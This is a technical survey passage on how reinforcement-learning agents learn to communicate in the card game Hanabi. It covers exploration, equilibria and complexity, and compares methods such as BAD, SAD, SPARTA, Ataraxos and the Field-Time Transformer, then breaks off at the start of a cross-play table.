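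*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in tasks with a separate message channel. If the task has a single best course of action without communication, a listener should ignore messages that are close enough to random. In the experiments, the hard part was starting to communicate. Agents often failed to use the channel at all, but those that began to use it meaningfully went on to find at least a locally optimal way of communicating.

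Training the players one at a time does not solve this. Sokota and colleagues note that if each player in turn finds the best response to the others, the team is certain to reach an equilibrium, but that equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from the best joint policy. Garrido-Merchán gives a minimal example in which two players each choose 0 or 1. They earn K points if both choose 1 and nothing if both choose 0, and they lose P points if their choices differ. Once both are choosing 0, the team loses P points if only one player switches, however large K is.

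Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*, tested learning algorithms on a game with this structure. Alice stands on a balcony, and Bob stands below beside a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Alice can see which it is, but Bob can see only whether she jumps. They succeed if Alice jumps when there is a trampoline and Bob pulls the lever because she jumped. But if Bob never pulls the lever, Alice should not jump, and if Alice never jumps, Bob has no reason to pull it.

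The best joint policy averages 0.1 points. MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for training teams, found it within 500,000 steps in 2 of 20 runs. QMIX, another standard algorithm, did so in none of 24 runs, although each used different settings. All the runs quickly learned to avoid the heavy penalties, but most then kept averaging zero points.

The finesse poses the same problem in Hanabi, because it works only if two players both depart from their usual play. Hu, Sokota and colleagues examined three agents that had learned three-player Hanabi without human data. Each agent had more than 1,000 chances to finesse in 1,000 games, but none did so unaided. When the researchers forced the first two players to make the right moves, the third player completed the finesse in only 32% to 43% of cases.

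They also compared two ways of using search during the game to improve an agent trained to imitate people. Searching over changes to only one player's action produced 3 finesses in 100 games, while searching over joint changes to two players' actions produced 29. A team can score well without finesses, but the comparison shows that a search can miss many coordinated plays if it changes only one player's action at a time.

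These failures also occur in small games. Sokota and colleagues ran several algorithms on the Tiny Hanabi Suite, six team games small enough to solve by checking every joint policy. They tuned each algorithm over nine settings and averaged the results of 32 runs. Independent Q-learning, in which each agent separately learns the value of its own actions, solved three of the six games. Three methods that were more elaborate each solved four games, and another solved only one. Q-learning solved all six when a single imaginary coordinator chose complete instructions for every player using only what everyone knew.

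Sometimes, though, a team does best to ignore information. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two rescuers must each choose one of two doors, and each has a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If they lose 2 points for splitting up, following their signals is best and averages 5.36. If they lose 20, following their signals averages −0.4, and they do better if they ignore the signals and both always choose the same door. Hanabi's strict score also punishes failed coordination heavily, which favors caution when an agent's partners are still unreliable.

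Bard and colleagues describe a babbling equilibrium in Hanabi itself, in which players do not try to communicate and ignore what others tell them. A learner should be less likely to get stuck there than in the invented game, because Hanabi clues are always true. At the start of a game, a player who learns that a card is a 1 can safely play it, even if the teammate chose the clue at random. A team also cannot avoid clues entirely, because nobody may discard while it has all eight tokens, so a player must either give a clue or play a card. The more serious risk is that a team learns to use the literal content of clues but never develops good conventions for conveying more than that.

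Giving a clue uses up a token, which may make this worse. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) analyses a speaker who has to give up a useful action to send a signal. In that setting, leaving an optimum where agents don't communicate can require a large jump in communicative ability, which gradual learning is unlikely to produce. Garrido-Merchán argues that a penalty for sending messages can sometimes help, because informative messages may become the only equilibrium if the penalty is larger in some situations than in others. In Hanabi every clue uses one token, whatever the player sees, so the analysis in *Mimicry* seems to fit better.

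### Exploration blurs signals

A reinforcement learning agent has to try actions whose value it has not yet learned. A common method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. In a team game, those random actions also make the agent's behavior harder for its teammates to interpret.

Hu and Foerster put this into the formula for updating a belief. If the teammate has |U| actions available, the probability of action u after history h becomes

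π(u | h) = (1 − ε) × [1 if u is the teammate's preferred action in h, otherwise 0] + ε/|U|.

Without exploration, the player can rule out every history in which the teammate would have preferred a different action, but the term ε/|U| that exploration adds keeps all of those histories possible.

Take another invented case with two clues. A card has a prior chance of 0.1 of being playable, and the signaller intends to give clue A only for playable cards. If the signaller never explores, A makes the listener certain that the card is playable. If the signaller picks a random clue 10% of the time, A follows 95% of playable cards and 5% of unplayable ones. The listener's belief after hearing A is

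(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68.

At an exploration rate of 20%, the listener's belief falls to 0.5, but with the payoffs of the earlier game it needs to be above two-thirds to justify playing. Playing in response to A is therefore barely worthwhile at the lower rate and a mistake at the higher one, even though the signaller's intended code is perfect at both. Once the listener stops responding, the signaller has no reason to keep the code.

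The effect is smaller when there are more actions, because each is chosen at random less often. With all 20 actions of two-player Hanabi available, a 10% exploration rate would leave the belief at about 0.95. But exploration weakens signals for rare situations most. If the signal is reserved for a situation that arises once in a hundred turns, the belief is only about 0.65.

When an agent tries a clue in a new situation, its teammate still interprets the clue in the old way. This may cause a misplay and mislead the exploring agent, even if the new use would work very well once both players had adopted it. Bard and colleagues warn that an agent exploring one action at a time can misjudge such changes because it ignores their effect on the rest of the protocol.

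Reducing the randomness only partly solves the problem, because agents need some of it to discover better policies. Many algorithms add a reward for varied behaviour, called an entropy bonus. Eccles and colleagues point out that this bonus pushes a speaker towards random messages, which makes babbling harder to escape. Two later methods, the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) and the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), let agents explore while keeping their actions informative.

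### Partners change, and everyone gets the same reward

The simplest way to train a team is to let each agent treat its teammates as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán explains that this is correct if the teammates' policies are fixed but fails if the teammates are learning too. An action that used to work with a teammate may stop working as that teammate's policy changes, a difficulty researchers call non-stationarity.

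Suppose the listener in the first invented game has played on clue A 100 times while the signaller was choosing at random. Those plays averaged −0.5 points, so the listener has learned to hold. The signaller now starts giving A only for playable cards, so every play on A would earn one point. A listener that weights all its experience equally would need 50 more plays to bring its average up to zero.

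But the listener now plays only when it explores. At an exploration rate of 10%, with half of its random actions being plays, it plays on one A clue in 20, and it would need to hear roughly 1,000 A clues to adapt. Meanwhile, it plays just as rarely on B clues, so the signaller gains nothing from the new code and may gradually stop using it. A listener that gave more weight to recent games would adapt sooner.

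Teammates' random moves also distort an agent's estimates of how good its actions are. Hu and Foerster note that an agent using independent Q-learning calculates the value of an action as if it will make its own best moves from then on, but still includes its teammates' exploration. Plans that rely on a precise response from a teammate therefore look worse during training than they would be afterwards, when teammates no longer explore.

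Most Hanabi researchers train a single neural network to play every seat. This removes the need to coordinate separate learning processes, but each player's partners still change with every update because they use the same network. An update that changes when the network gives a clue can also change how it interprets one.

The shared reward also makes it hard to work out whose actions produced a result, a problem called credit assignment. In the first example of play, the team scored only when Player 2 played the blue 1, although two teammates' clues had made that possible. The team would have received the same point if Player 2 had played it on a guess. After a misplay, the reward does not show whether the clue was misleading or the listener misread it. If someone discards a card the team needs, the loss may not show until many turns later.

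### Results from complexity theory

Finding the best joint policy is extremely hard in general. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein et al., 2002) showed that the problem is NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs, even with only two agents and fewer time steps than states. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in NEXP, the class of problems for which a correctly guessed answer can be checked in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The corresponding problem for one agent that sees the whole state can be solved in polynomial time.

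The number of possible policies gives some idea of the difficulty. Suppose two agents each have two actions and receive one of two observations per step. Over three steps, each agent must choose an action for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories, which gives 2⁷ = 128 policies per agent and 128² = 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies.

Bernstein and colleagues proved their result with a puzzle about covering a huge grid with tiles, where certain tiles are not allowed next to each other. Each of two agents privately receives a location on the grid and must name the tile that belongs there. They can avoid a negative expected reward only if both always answer from the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Finding a good joint policy is therefore as hard as finding the tiling. Whether an answer is right depends on the answers for other locations, much as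 the meaning of a clue in Hanabi depends on the rest of the policy.

Sokota and colleagues report that finding a near-optimal policy is also NEXP-complete. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, studied several classes of team problem and found that letting the agents communicate, directly or indirectly, did not change the worst-case complexity of any class.

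These results describe the worst cases in a family of problems that can grow without limit, whereas Hanabi is a single problem of fixed size. The same caution applies to the proof, described earlier, that a generalised Hanabi is NP-hard. Baffier and colleagues explain that exhaustive search solves a game with a fixed number of cards in constant time, so researchers have to let the deck grow before they can study the game's complexity. That constant time may still be far too long for the search to be practical.

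Neither result establishes how hard the 50-card game is. WTFWThat's scores show that an ordinary computer program can implement a nearly perfect policy for the five-player version. The hard part for learning agents is finding such a policy from experience.

### The first learning agents in 2019

Bard and colleagues tested two general-purpose learning methods when they introduced the benchmark. One of them, Rainbow, learns to estimate the future reward from each possible action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Their version received the current observation and the last action but had no memory of earlier turns. It trained for 100 million steps, which took about seven days on one graphics processor.

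The other was the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA). In an actor-critic method, one part of the system learns a policy and another learns to predict the score, which helps to show whether an action turned out better than expected. ACHA had a memory of the game so far and trained for 20 billion steps, 200 times as many as Rainbow. Each run used a population of 30 to 50 agents and adjusted their learning settings during training. Bard and colleagues estimated that a population of 30 used 100 processor-years of computation, though they thought this was probably too high.

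The table gives the average strict scores of the best agents in self-play, with the share of perfect games in brackets:

| Players | Rainbow | ACHA | Best hand-written program tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.64 (2.5%) | 22.73 (15.1%) | 22.99 (29.6%) |
| 3 | 18.71 (0.2%) | 20.24 (1.1%) | 24.20 (49.1%) |
| 4 | 18.00 (0%) | 21.57 (2.4%) | 24.83 (87.2%) |
| 5 | 15.26 (0%) | 16.80 (0%) | 24.89 (91.5%) |

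ACHA nearly matched the best program with two players but was eight points behind with five. The hand-written programs in the last three rows use the hat code. I see no sign in the learning agents' scores that they discovered anything similar, which would have required every player to adopt the same numbering of clues at about the same time.

ACHA's scores also don't show how often learning failed, because training could drop settings and agents that were doing badly. Bard and colleagues therefore trained 50 two-player agents independently, without this adjustment, all with the settings that had worked best before. About a third still scored below 15 points and no longer seemed to be improving. Because the settings were identical, these runs differed from the successful ones only by chance. This is strong evidence that learners get stuck in poor policies, though it does not show which of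 the difficulties above was responsible.

Rainbow's runs were much more alike than ACHA's, but they all settled on a limited style of play. The agents mostly gave rank clues, typically to show that the teammate's newest card was playable. They gave colour clues a third to a quarter as often as ACHA did and showed no sign of a convention for what the colours meant.

Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons for the similarity between runs. An agent with almost no memory has fewer strategies to choose from. Also, early random play loses every game, so all the runs may have first learned that every action is worth about zero, which would give them effectively the same starting point. Rainbow stopped exploring at random within its first 1,000 training steps, which Hu and Foerster regard as a makeshift way to keep its clues readable.

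ACHA scored higher than Rainbow at every team size, but it had both more experience and a better memory, so it is unclear from this comparison which mattered more. The ACHA runs that had stalled did not recover with more experience. BAD, which Bard and colleagues included only for two players, outscored both.

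## How did agents trained with copies of themselves reach near-perfect scores?

BAD was the first of several methods that made self-play work in Hanabi. The early methods added mechanisms for interpreting teammates' actions, but later ones left most of these out. By November 2026 the best learned agents averaged between 24.78 and 24.96 points, depending on the number of players.

### BAD: a belief that every player can compute

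To avoid the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, Foerster and colleagues use a public belief about all the hidden hands. It is based only on what every player has seen: the clues, plays and discards, and the number of copies left of each card. Every player can therefore compute the same belief.

A player who acted on the public belief alone would ignore what they can see in their partner's hand. BAD therefore uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only the public information. On each turn, the coordinator issues an instruction, which Foerster and colleagues call a partial policy, that gives an action for each hand the partner might hold. The acting player looks at the partner's cards and takes the matching action.

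Since everyone knows the instruction, everyone can reason backwards from the action. Let f be what the acting player privately sees, B(f) its probability under the public belief, π̂ the instruction and u the action taken. The new belief is

B′(f) = B(f) / Σ B(f′) if π̂(f) = u, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over every f′ for which the instruction also gives u. Suppose the instruction is to name red if the partner has a red card and their newest card is playable, and to discard otherwise. If the player names red, every hand whose newest card is unplayable drops out of the belief.

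BAD reconciles exploration with communication by keeping randomness out of the instruction itself. The network gives a probability for each action in each possible case. The players share a random seed before the game, and on each turn they all use it to draw one definite action per case. The team can therefore try new instructions while every player knows which one is in use. In the earlier example, the signaller picked a random clue 10% of the time, so the listener could never be sure what clue A meant. If the two drew the whole code together, with the same probabilities, about 90% of the codes would separate playable from unplayable cards perfectly. The listener would also know when they had drawn a useless code, and could ignore the clue.

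The exact calculation is far too large for Hanabi, because two players can start with any of 6.2 × 10¹³ pairs of hands. BAD keeps a separate distribution for each card position instead. For position i and card identity c, it computes

B(i, c) ∝ (copies of c left − copies expected in other positions) × [1 if the clues allow c, otherwise 0] × L(i, c).

The first factor corrects for cards that are probably elsewhere. If one red 5 is left and another position holds it with probability 0.6, only 0.4 of a copy remains for this position. Correcting one position changes the others, so BAD repeats the correction several times. The last factor, L, represents the conventions. After each action, BAD samples possible hands, 3,000 in training and 20,000 in testing. Among the sampled hands with card c in position i, it finds the share in which the instruction would have produced the observed action, then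 multiplies L(i, c) by that share.

Treating the card positions separately loses some information, such as the fact that exactly one of two cards is playable. Even so, BAD's beliefs were about 40% less uncertain about the hands than beliefs based on card counts and the literal content of clues.

Some of the agents' conventions are easy to interpret. When an agent named red or yellow, its partner played its own newest card on the next turn more than 80% of the time. When an agent named white or blue, the partner discarded its newest card over a quarter of the time. Agents also sometimes played a card that did not fit, giving up a life to give their partner information.

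In the two-player game, BAD averaged 24.17 points under the lenient score, which it was trained to maximise, and 23.92 under the strict one. It won 58.6% of its games. Foerster and colleagues also trained two recurrent networks without the Bayesian update. These networks carry a memory from turn to turn, and the better one averaged 23.92 under the lenient score and won 47.5% of its games. So the public belief helped, but a network that learned its own way of interpreting actions averaged only a quarter of a point less.

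### SAD: explore, but show the intended move

Hu and Foerster wanted the same benefit without the explicit belief, which requires a lot of computation and programmed knowledge of the game. They reasoned that teammates can learn from the action an agent would have preferred, even if the agent doesn't take it.

In SAD, an agent therefore produces two actions on each training turn. The game carries out the first, which is sometimes random. The second is the greedy action, which has the highest estimated value, and teammates receive it as an extra input on the next turn. The exploration rate ε then drops out of the formula for updating a belief, so teammates can again rule out every history in which the agent would have preferred a different action.

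This would be cheating in a real game, but the agents need it only during training. After training, they stop exploring and always take the greedy action, so that action goes into both inputs.

SAD uses a recurrent network that learns its own summary of the past, rather than calculating beliefs. To encourage the network to extract information from teammates' actions, Hu and Foerster added an optional auxiliary task: predicting hidden information about the cards from what the network has seen and done. With this task, the network learns during training from the correct answers to its predictions as well as from the score.

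Another problem, described in the previous section, is that teammates' random mistakes distort an agent's estimate of an action's value. To deal with this, these agents learn one value for the whole team, which is the sum of a separate value for each player. They can then estimate an action's value as if every player will choose their best action from the next turn on.

Hu and Foerster trained each version 13 times and averaged the scores. With five players, plain recurrent Q-learning scored 20.60, adding the team value raised this to 21.18, and then adding the greedy action raised it to 22.06. With three players, the team value added 0.69 points and the greedy action added nothing. With two players, all three versions scored within 0.1 points of each other. The auxiliary task clearly helped only two-player teams and lowered the scores of larger ones. Hu and Foerster left explaining this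 to future work.

Even without SAD's greedy-action input, the average run beat the best ACHA agent at every team size, and by almost four points with five players. Hu and Foerster had combined several established improvements to Q-learning and ran 6,400 games at once on a single machine with two graphics processors. Most of the progress since ACHA came from these changes, and the greedy-action input added a smaller amount, mainly for larger teams.

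### SPARTA: thinking during the game

BAD and SAD choose each move with a trained network and do not look ahead. Chess and Go programs also search, simulating possible continuations before they move. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) brought search to Hanabi with a method called SPARTA.

The team first agrees on a policy, which Lerer and colleagues call the blueprint. It can be a learned network or a hand-written program. In single-agent search, one player searches and the others always follow the blueprint. The searching player does the following:

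1. It keeps a list of every hand it could be holding, with probabilities. When a teammate acts, it removes the hands with which the blueprint would have made that teammate do something else.
2. On its own turn, it draws hands from this belief. For each legal action, it simulates the rest of the game many times, with everyone, itself included, following the blueprint after that action.
3. It takes the action with the best average score, provided that this beats the blueprint's choice by at least 0.05 points.

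After simulating each action at least 100 times, the search saves time by dropping those that are clearly worse than the best. Dropping these actions and applying the 0.05-point threshold cut the number of simulations about tenfold.

When the searcher departs from the blueprint, its partners still interpret its action as if it had followed the blueprint. This doesn't distort the calculation, because the simulated partners misread the action in the same way. If a clue would lead a partner to misplay, the misplay also happens in the simulations, and the clue gets a low score.

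Problems arise when a second player also searches. Suppose players following the blueprint name red only when the partner's newest card is playable, but the first player's search leads it to name red for another reason. The second player, interpreting the hint according to the blueprint, rules out every hand in which its newest card is unplayable, including the hand it actually holds. Its own search then simulates games from false assumptions. Lerer and colleagues found that teams whose members searched independently performed poorly.

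Every player repeats the others' searches exactly, using the same random seed. The second player doesn't know its own cards, which the first player could see, so it has to run the first player's search for every hand it might hold. In a two-player game, there can be nearly 10 million of these. The players therefore agree on a limit. If there are more possible hands than the limit, they can postpone the repeated search until later clues and plays have ruled out enough of them. Until a player has caught up, it follows the blueprint.

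With SmartBot as the blueprint, single-agent search took about 2 core-hours per game, and multi-agent search with a limit of 10,000 hands took about 90. If the work were spread evenly over one of the 40-core machines Lerer and colleagues used, a game would take three minutes with single-agent search and two and a quarter hours with multi-agent search. Multi-agent search needed about a thousand times as many simulations, and the team searched on 86% of turns instead of 50%. SmartBot's average score was 22.99 without search, 24.21 with single-agent search and 24.48 with multi-agent search, so single-agent search produced most of the improvement with a small part of the computation.

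Surprisingly, SmartBot with one searching player beat SAD's best unaided score of 24.08, even though the search didn't change SmartBot's conventions. Many of SmartBot's lost points must therefore have come from poor choices within those conventions. With SAD as the blueprint, one searcher raised the two-player score to 24.53, and multi-agent search raised it to 24.61, with 75.5% of games perfect. Lerer and colleagues had no reliable statistics for people, but experienced players guessed that the best human pairs might get perfect scores in 60% to 70% of games if that were their only goal.

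Lerer and colleagues also proved that search cannot make a team worse, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows:

V(search) ≥ V(blueprint) − 2TΔ|A| / √N.

Here V is the expected score, T the longest possible game, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulations per decision. For two-player Hanabi, T is 89, Δ is 25 and |A| is 20. With 10,000 simulations per decision, the theorem allows a loss of up to 890 points, although the maximum score is 25. Bringing the possible loss below one point would take about 8 billion simulations per decision. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but the measured scores are much better evidence that it works in practice.

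Players can also learn from search. Lerer and colleagues trained a network to imitate SmartBot with one player using search. The network scored 23.32 without searching, keeping about a quarter of the improvement from search. Adding search again raised its score to 24.37.

Later methods were designed to search with less computation or look further ahead. SPARTA searches over one action at a time. According to *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021), planning one move for each of two players would mean comparing about 20²⁰ joint policies, because the second player needs a response to each possible action by the first. RL Search, the method in that paper, avoids this comparison by training the network further during the game for the current position. Grooten and colleagues list its two-player score as 24.62, practically the same as SPARTA's. RL Search was clearly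 better in a harder version with only two information tokens, where the blueprint left more room for improvement.

*Learned Belief Search* (2021) replaced SPARTA's exact list of possible hands with a neural network that generates plausible ones. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) kept the search close to a policy trained to imitate people. The resulting agent predicted human moves at least as well as the imitation policy did and scored far better in self-play.

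### Simpler training returns

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a general-purpose method with nothing in it about beliefs or teammates. It plays a batch of games, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and makes the better ones more likely. The estimate is called the advantage, A. If r is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

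min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" keeps r within the given range. Here ε is the size of that range, usually 0.2, and has nothing to do with exploration. If a good action had a probability of 10%, PPO stops rewarding further increases from that batch once it reaches 12%. In self-play this also limits how far an agent's partners can change between one batch and the next.

PPO did worse than an older, simpler policy-gradient method in one early test. Grooten and colleagues compared the two in a two-player version of Hanabi where the players could see their own cards. PPO learned faster at first but then stalled, averaging 20.66 points and winning 13.5% of its games, while the simpler method averaged 23.72 points and won 44.5%. Nobody needed to communicate in this version, so hidden information cannot explain the result. Grooten and colleagues updated their network after about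 1,000 turns of play, whereas a later PPO-style agent described below used more than 260,000 turns per update. This difference may partly explain PPO's weaker result, though no experiment has isolated its effect.

MAPPO, the multi-agent form of PPO, did better in the real game, and its two-player scores came close to the best of the time. During training, its critic, which predicts the score, can see all the cards, and this helps with credit assignment. After a good clue, the critic can raise its prediction at once, without waiting several turns for someone to play the card. The player's own network never receives the hidden cards, so it must use the same policy for all deals that look the same from its seat. The critic can therefore guide the network's learning without giving it hidden information during play, and is no longer needed after training.

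Such a critic is not essential. Forkel and colleagues (2025) used independent PPO, in which the critic receives only the player's own observations, with a standard recurrent network. Fan and Farina quote average scores from this work of 24.51, 24.76, 24.59 and 24.09 for two to five players. These averages, achieved without search, are well above those of SAD's best runs.

Ataraxos, the system introduced in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, combines this kind of training with search. Its designers built it for Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identities of its 40 pieces, and then applied the same techniques to Hanabi. They start with large updates and strong regularisation, which keeps the policy from settling on a few actions too early, and reduce both during training. Without this balance, learning under hidden information tends to cycle through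 the same strategies or become unstable. The Hanabi policy trained for two days on a single graphics processor, and a second network, which predicts hidden hands, trained for one more day.

When it searches, Ataraxos draws hands from the second network, plays out 10,000 simulated games per decision and shifts its policy towards the actions that scored best. Each player can do this without repeating the others' searches. The table shows what happened as more members of a team searched, with the share of perfect games in brackets:

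| Players searching | 2-player team | 5-player team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.45 (69.6%) | 23.49 (26.8%) |
| 1 | 24.61 (75.7%) | 24.01 (39.2%) |
| 2 | 24.65 (77.5%) | 24.21 (47.4%) |
| 3 | – | 24.34 (53.9%) |
| 4 | – | 24.39 (56.8%) |
| 5 | – | 24.41 (58.1%) |

Each additional searcher helped, but by less than the one before. This differs from what Lerer and colleagues found when SPARTA players searched independently. One likely reason is that Ataraxos adjusts its original policy instead of simply taking the action with the best simulated score. An action to which the network assigns a very low probability is chosen only if it scores clearly better in the simulations, so players who search still act mostly as their partners expect.

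### The Field-Time Transformer

Most of the agents so far read the game as a long list of numbers describing the position. They pass this list to an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network that compresses everything it has seen into one fixed-size memory. *Field-Time Transformers* (Fan and Farina, November 30, 2026) changed how agents read the game.

The network divides information about the game into eleven parallel streams, called fields. There is one for each of the five colours, one for each of the five ranks, and a global one for everything else, such as the tokens, the lives and the last action. The red stream records the height of the red stack, the red cards already played or discarded, the red cards in teammates' hands, and which cards in any hand could still be red given the clues. The stream for 3s records the same kind of information about 3s.

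The network processes the streams with attention, an operation in which each item gathers information from others and learns which of them matter. On every turn it goes through three stages:

1. Each stream looks back over its own last 32 steps.
2. The eleven streams exchange information about the present position.
3. Each stream passes through a small network that further processes what it has gathered.

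The network repeats this six times, then computes the probability of each action from the stream that action concerns. The probability of naming red comes from the red stream, and that of naming 3s from the 3s stream. The probabilities of plays and discards come from the global stream, because these actions specify a position in the hand. The colour and rank streams share their weights, so what the network learns about red clues can help it with blue ones. Each stream also has its own learned label, so the team can give red and blue different meanings.

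Fan and Farina trained the network with a variant of PPO and a critic that sees every card. The only reward was the final score. They did three runs for each team size, each lasting about 10.5 billion timesteps, or more than 115 million games. The average scores for two, three, four and five players were 24.78, 24.96, 24.95 and 24.86. Without searching, the agents won 88.8% of five-player games, compared with 58.1% for Ataraxos when all five players search.

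To measure how much the architecture contributed, three other networks were trained for the same number of steps with the same critic. One was an LSTM that used about as much computation per decision as the original network but had more than ten times as many parameters. Another was an LSTM with about as many parameters as the original. The third kept the streams but had no access to earlier time steps.

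| Network | Parameters | 2 players | 3 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-Time Transformer | 2.56 million | 24.78 (84.7%) | 24.96 (97.1%) |
| Streams without history | 2.55 million | 24.73 (82.4%) | 24.95 (96.1%) |
| LSTM, equal computation | 27.70 million | 24.55 (73.2%) | 24.74 (83.4%) |
| LSTM, equal parameters | 2.81 million | 24.47 (68.8%) | 24.60 (76.0%) |

Most of the advantage comes from dividing the position into colours and ranks. Adding the game's history raises the share of perfect games by only one or two percentage points. The network without history still receives the last action and everything the clues have literally revealed, but not who gave an earlier clue or what happened just before it. Teams can evidently reach almost 25 points with conventions that need very little memory.

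Fan and Farina ran these comparisons only for two and three players. The improvement over earlier learned agents was largest with five players, and it is unclear how much of that improvement comes from the architecture.

### How the methods compare

The table below gives average strict scores in self-play, with the share of perfect games in brackets where the researchers reported it. "Search" means the agents simulate continuations, or train further, during the game.

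| Method | Search | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAD | no | 23.92 (58.6%) | – | – | – |
| SAD | no | 24.01 (52.4%) | 23.93 (48.1%) | 23.81 (41.5%) | 23.01 (13.9%) |
| SAD with auxiliary task | no | 24.08 (56.1%) | 23.81 (49.7%) | 23.47 (33.9%) | 22.25 (7.3%) |
| Independent PPO | no | 24.51 | 24.76 | 24.59 | 24.09 |
| Ataraxos | no | 24.45 (69.6%) | 24.61 (77.6%) | 24.47 (68.5%) | 23.49 (26.8%) |
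| Field-Time Transformer | no | 24.78 (84.7%) | 24.96 (97.1%) | 24.95 (95.8%) | 24.86 (88.8%) |
| WTFWThat (hand-written) | no | 19.45 (0.3%) | 24.20 (49.1%) | 24.83 (87.2%) | 24.89 (91.5%) |
| SPARTA with a learned blueprint | yes | 24.61 (75.5%) | 24.61 (74.5%) | 24.49 (64.2%) | 23.91 (32.9%) |
| RL Search | yes | 24.62 (75.9%) | – | – | – |
| Ataraxos, all players searching | yes | 24.65 (77.5%) | 24.86 (89.9%) | 24.85 (88.4%) | 24.41 (58.1%) |
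| SPARTA with WTFWThat | yes | – | 24.83 (85.9%) | 24.96 (96.4%) | 24.94 (95.5%) |

The SAD rows show the best of 13 runs, while the rows for independent PPO and the Field-Time Transformer show averages over several runs, so the table slightly understates the progress since SAD. SPARTA's two-player result with a learned blueprint uses multi-agent search, and its results for larger teams use search by one player.

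Fan and Farina write that their agents' scores exceed every published result they know of, including those of agents that search. This is true of learned agents, but their comparison leaves out hand-written ones. WTFWThat, a hand-written agent that uses the hat code, averaged 24.89 with five players in tests published by Bard and colleagues in 2019, compared with 24.86 for the Field-Time Transformer. With search, WTFWThat reaches 24.94. With four players, the new agents beat WTFWThat without search but score slightly lower than WTFWThat with search, 24.95 to 24.96. The new agents hold the record for two and three players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* makes a similar claim for Ataraxos at every team size, but it is also false for four and five players if agents that use the hat code are included.

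The new results also show that a perfect score is impossible in at most about 15% of two-player deals, down from the limit of 24% given earlier, and in at most about 3% of three-player deals.

### Which difficulties were fundamental?

In 2019, exploration looked like a deep problem because it conflicts with communication. BAD addressed this with an explicit belief, and SAD by letting agents see their teammates' intended moves. The PPO agents explore by sampling actions from their own policy, which becomes less random during training. The conflict probably slows their learning, but they overcome it without either method and score higher than both BAD and SAD.

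More experience does not explain the progress either, since ACHA trained for 20 billion steps and BAD for 16 billion, both more than the Field-Time Transformer. In the three-player game, ACHA averaged 20.24 points and won 1.1% of its games. The larger LSTM in Fan and Farina's comparison, also a recurrent network, averaged 24.74 and won 83.4% after about half as many steps. The Field-Time Transformer raised this to 24.96 and 97.1%. By this comparison, better training accounts for about 4.5 points and the new architecture for about 0.2. These figures are rough because the two recurrent networks differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to conclude that better training contributed more.

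Agents still need a lot of experience. In the two-player game, the Field-Time Transformer needed about 790 million steps to overtake the Ataraxos policy without search, nearly eight times what Bard and colleagues allow in the sample-limited regime.

Poor equilibria have also become much less of an obstacle. About a third of the 50 identical ACHA runs stalled below 15 points, whereas the three Field-Time Transformer runs for each team size finished within 0.02 points of each other. But similar scores do not prove that the agents found the best policy. With five players, the hat code with search wins about 7 more games in every 100 than they do, so better conventions or better play must exist. Fan and Farina do not analyse the agents' conventions, so their paper does not show whether the five-player teams discovered something like the hat code.

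All these methods rely on the partner having the right policy, because the meaning of a clue depends on the whole policy of the player who gives it. Self-play guarantees such a partner. BAD's players share their instructions and random seed, SPARTA's have the exact blueprint policy, and a single network plays every seat in a Field-Time Transformer team. Lerer and colleagues considered this reasonable for machines designed to work together, such as robots in one factory or self-driving cars from one company. They left open how well search would work if an agent had only an imperfect model of its partner's policy.

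## Why do strong agents fail with partners they did not train with?

Two Hanabi agents can each average more than 20 points with copies of themselves and score almost nothing together. This can happen even when both learned by the same method, because chance can lead them to different conventions. For example, training gives an agent no reason to prefer one colour over another for a given message, so two agents may choose different colours. The Other-Play training method removes that kind of arbitrary choice, but agents can still disagree in other ways.

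### Cross-play

In self-play, both seats of a two-player team belong to one joint policy. If team A has learned policy A¹ for the first player and A² for the second, its self-play score is J(A¹, A²), the average number of points they make together. Cross-play tests together agents that trained separately. Researchers take one player from team A and one from team B, try both seatings and average the results:

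XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(A¹, B²) + J(B¹, A²)].

If A and B are the same team, this is its self-play score. For larger teams, *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) takes each player from a different training run and averages the score over the possible seatings.

To test a training method, researchers usually run it several times and record how well the resulting agents play together in a square table, with a row and a column for each run. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. The gap between the two averages shows how much the agents depend on partners they trained with. If the runs differ only in their random seed, this is called inter-seed cross-play.

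This is the standard measure of zero-shot coordination, the task of cooperating at the first meeting with a partner that trained independently. In that task, both agents have been trained to work with unfamiliar partners. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner may be any agent, including one that has only ever played with itself.

### Eleven agents meet in 2019

Bard and colleagues took the ten best of their 50 identical two-player ACHA runs and added their best Rainbow agent. Each pair played 1,000 games, with the starting player chosen at random. The table gives the average strict scores for six of the eleven agents, including the pair that did best together and the two agents that did worst with others.

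| | ACHA 1 | ACHA 3 | ACHA 4 | ACHA 5 | ACHA 8 | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
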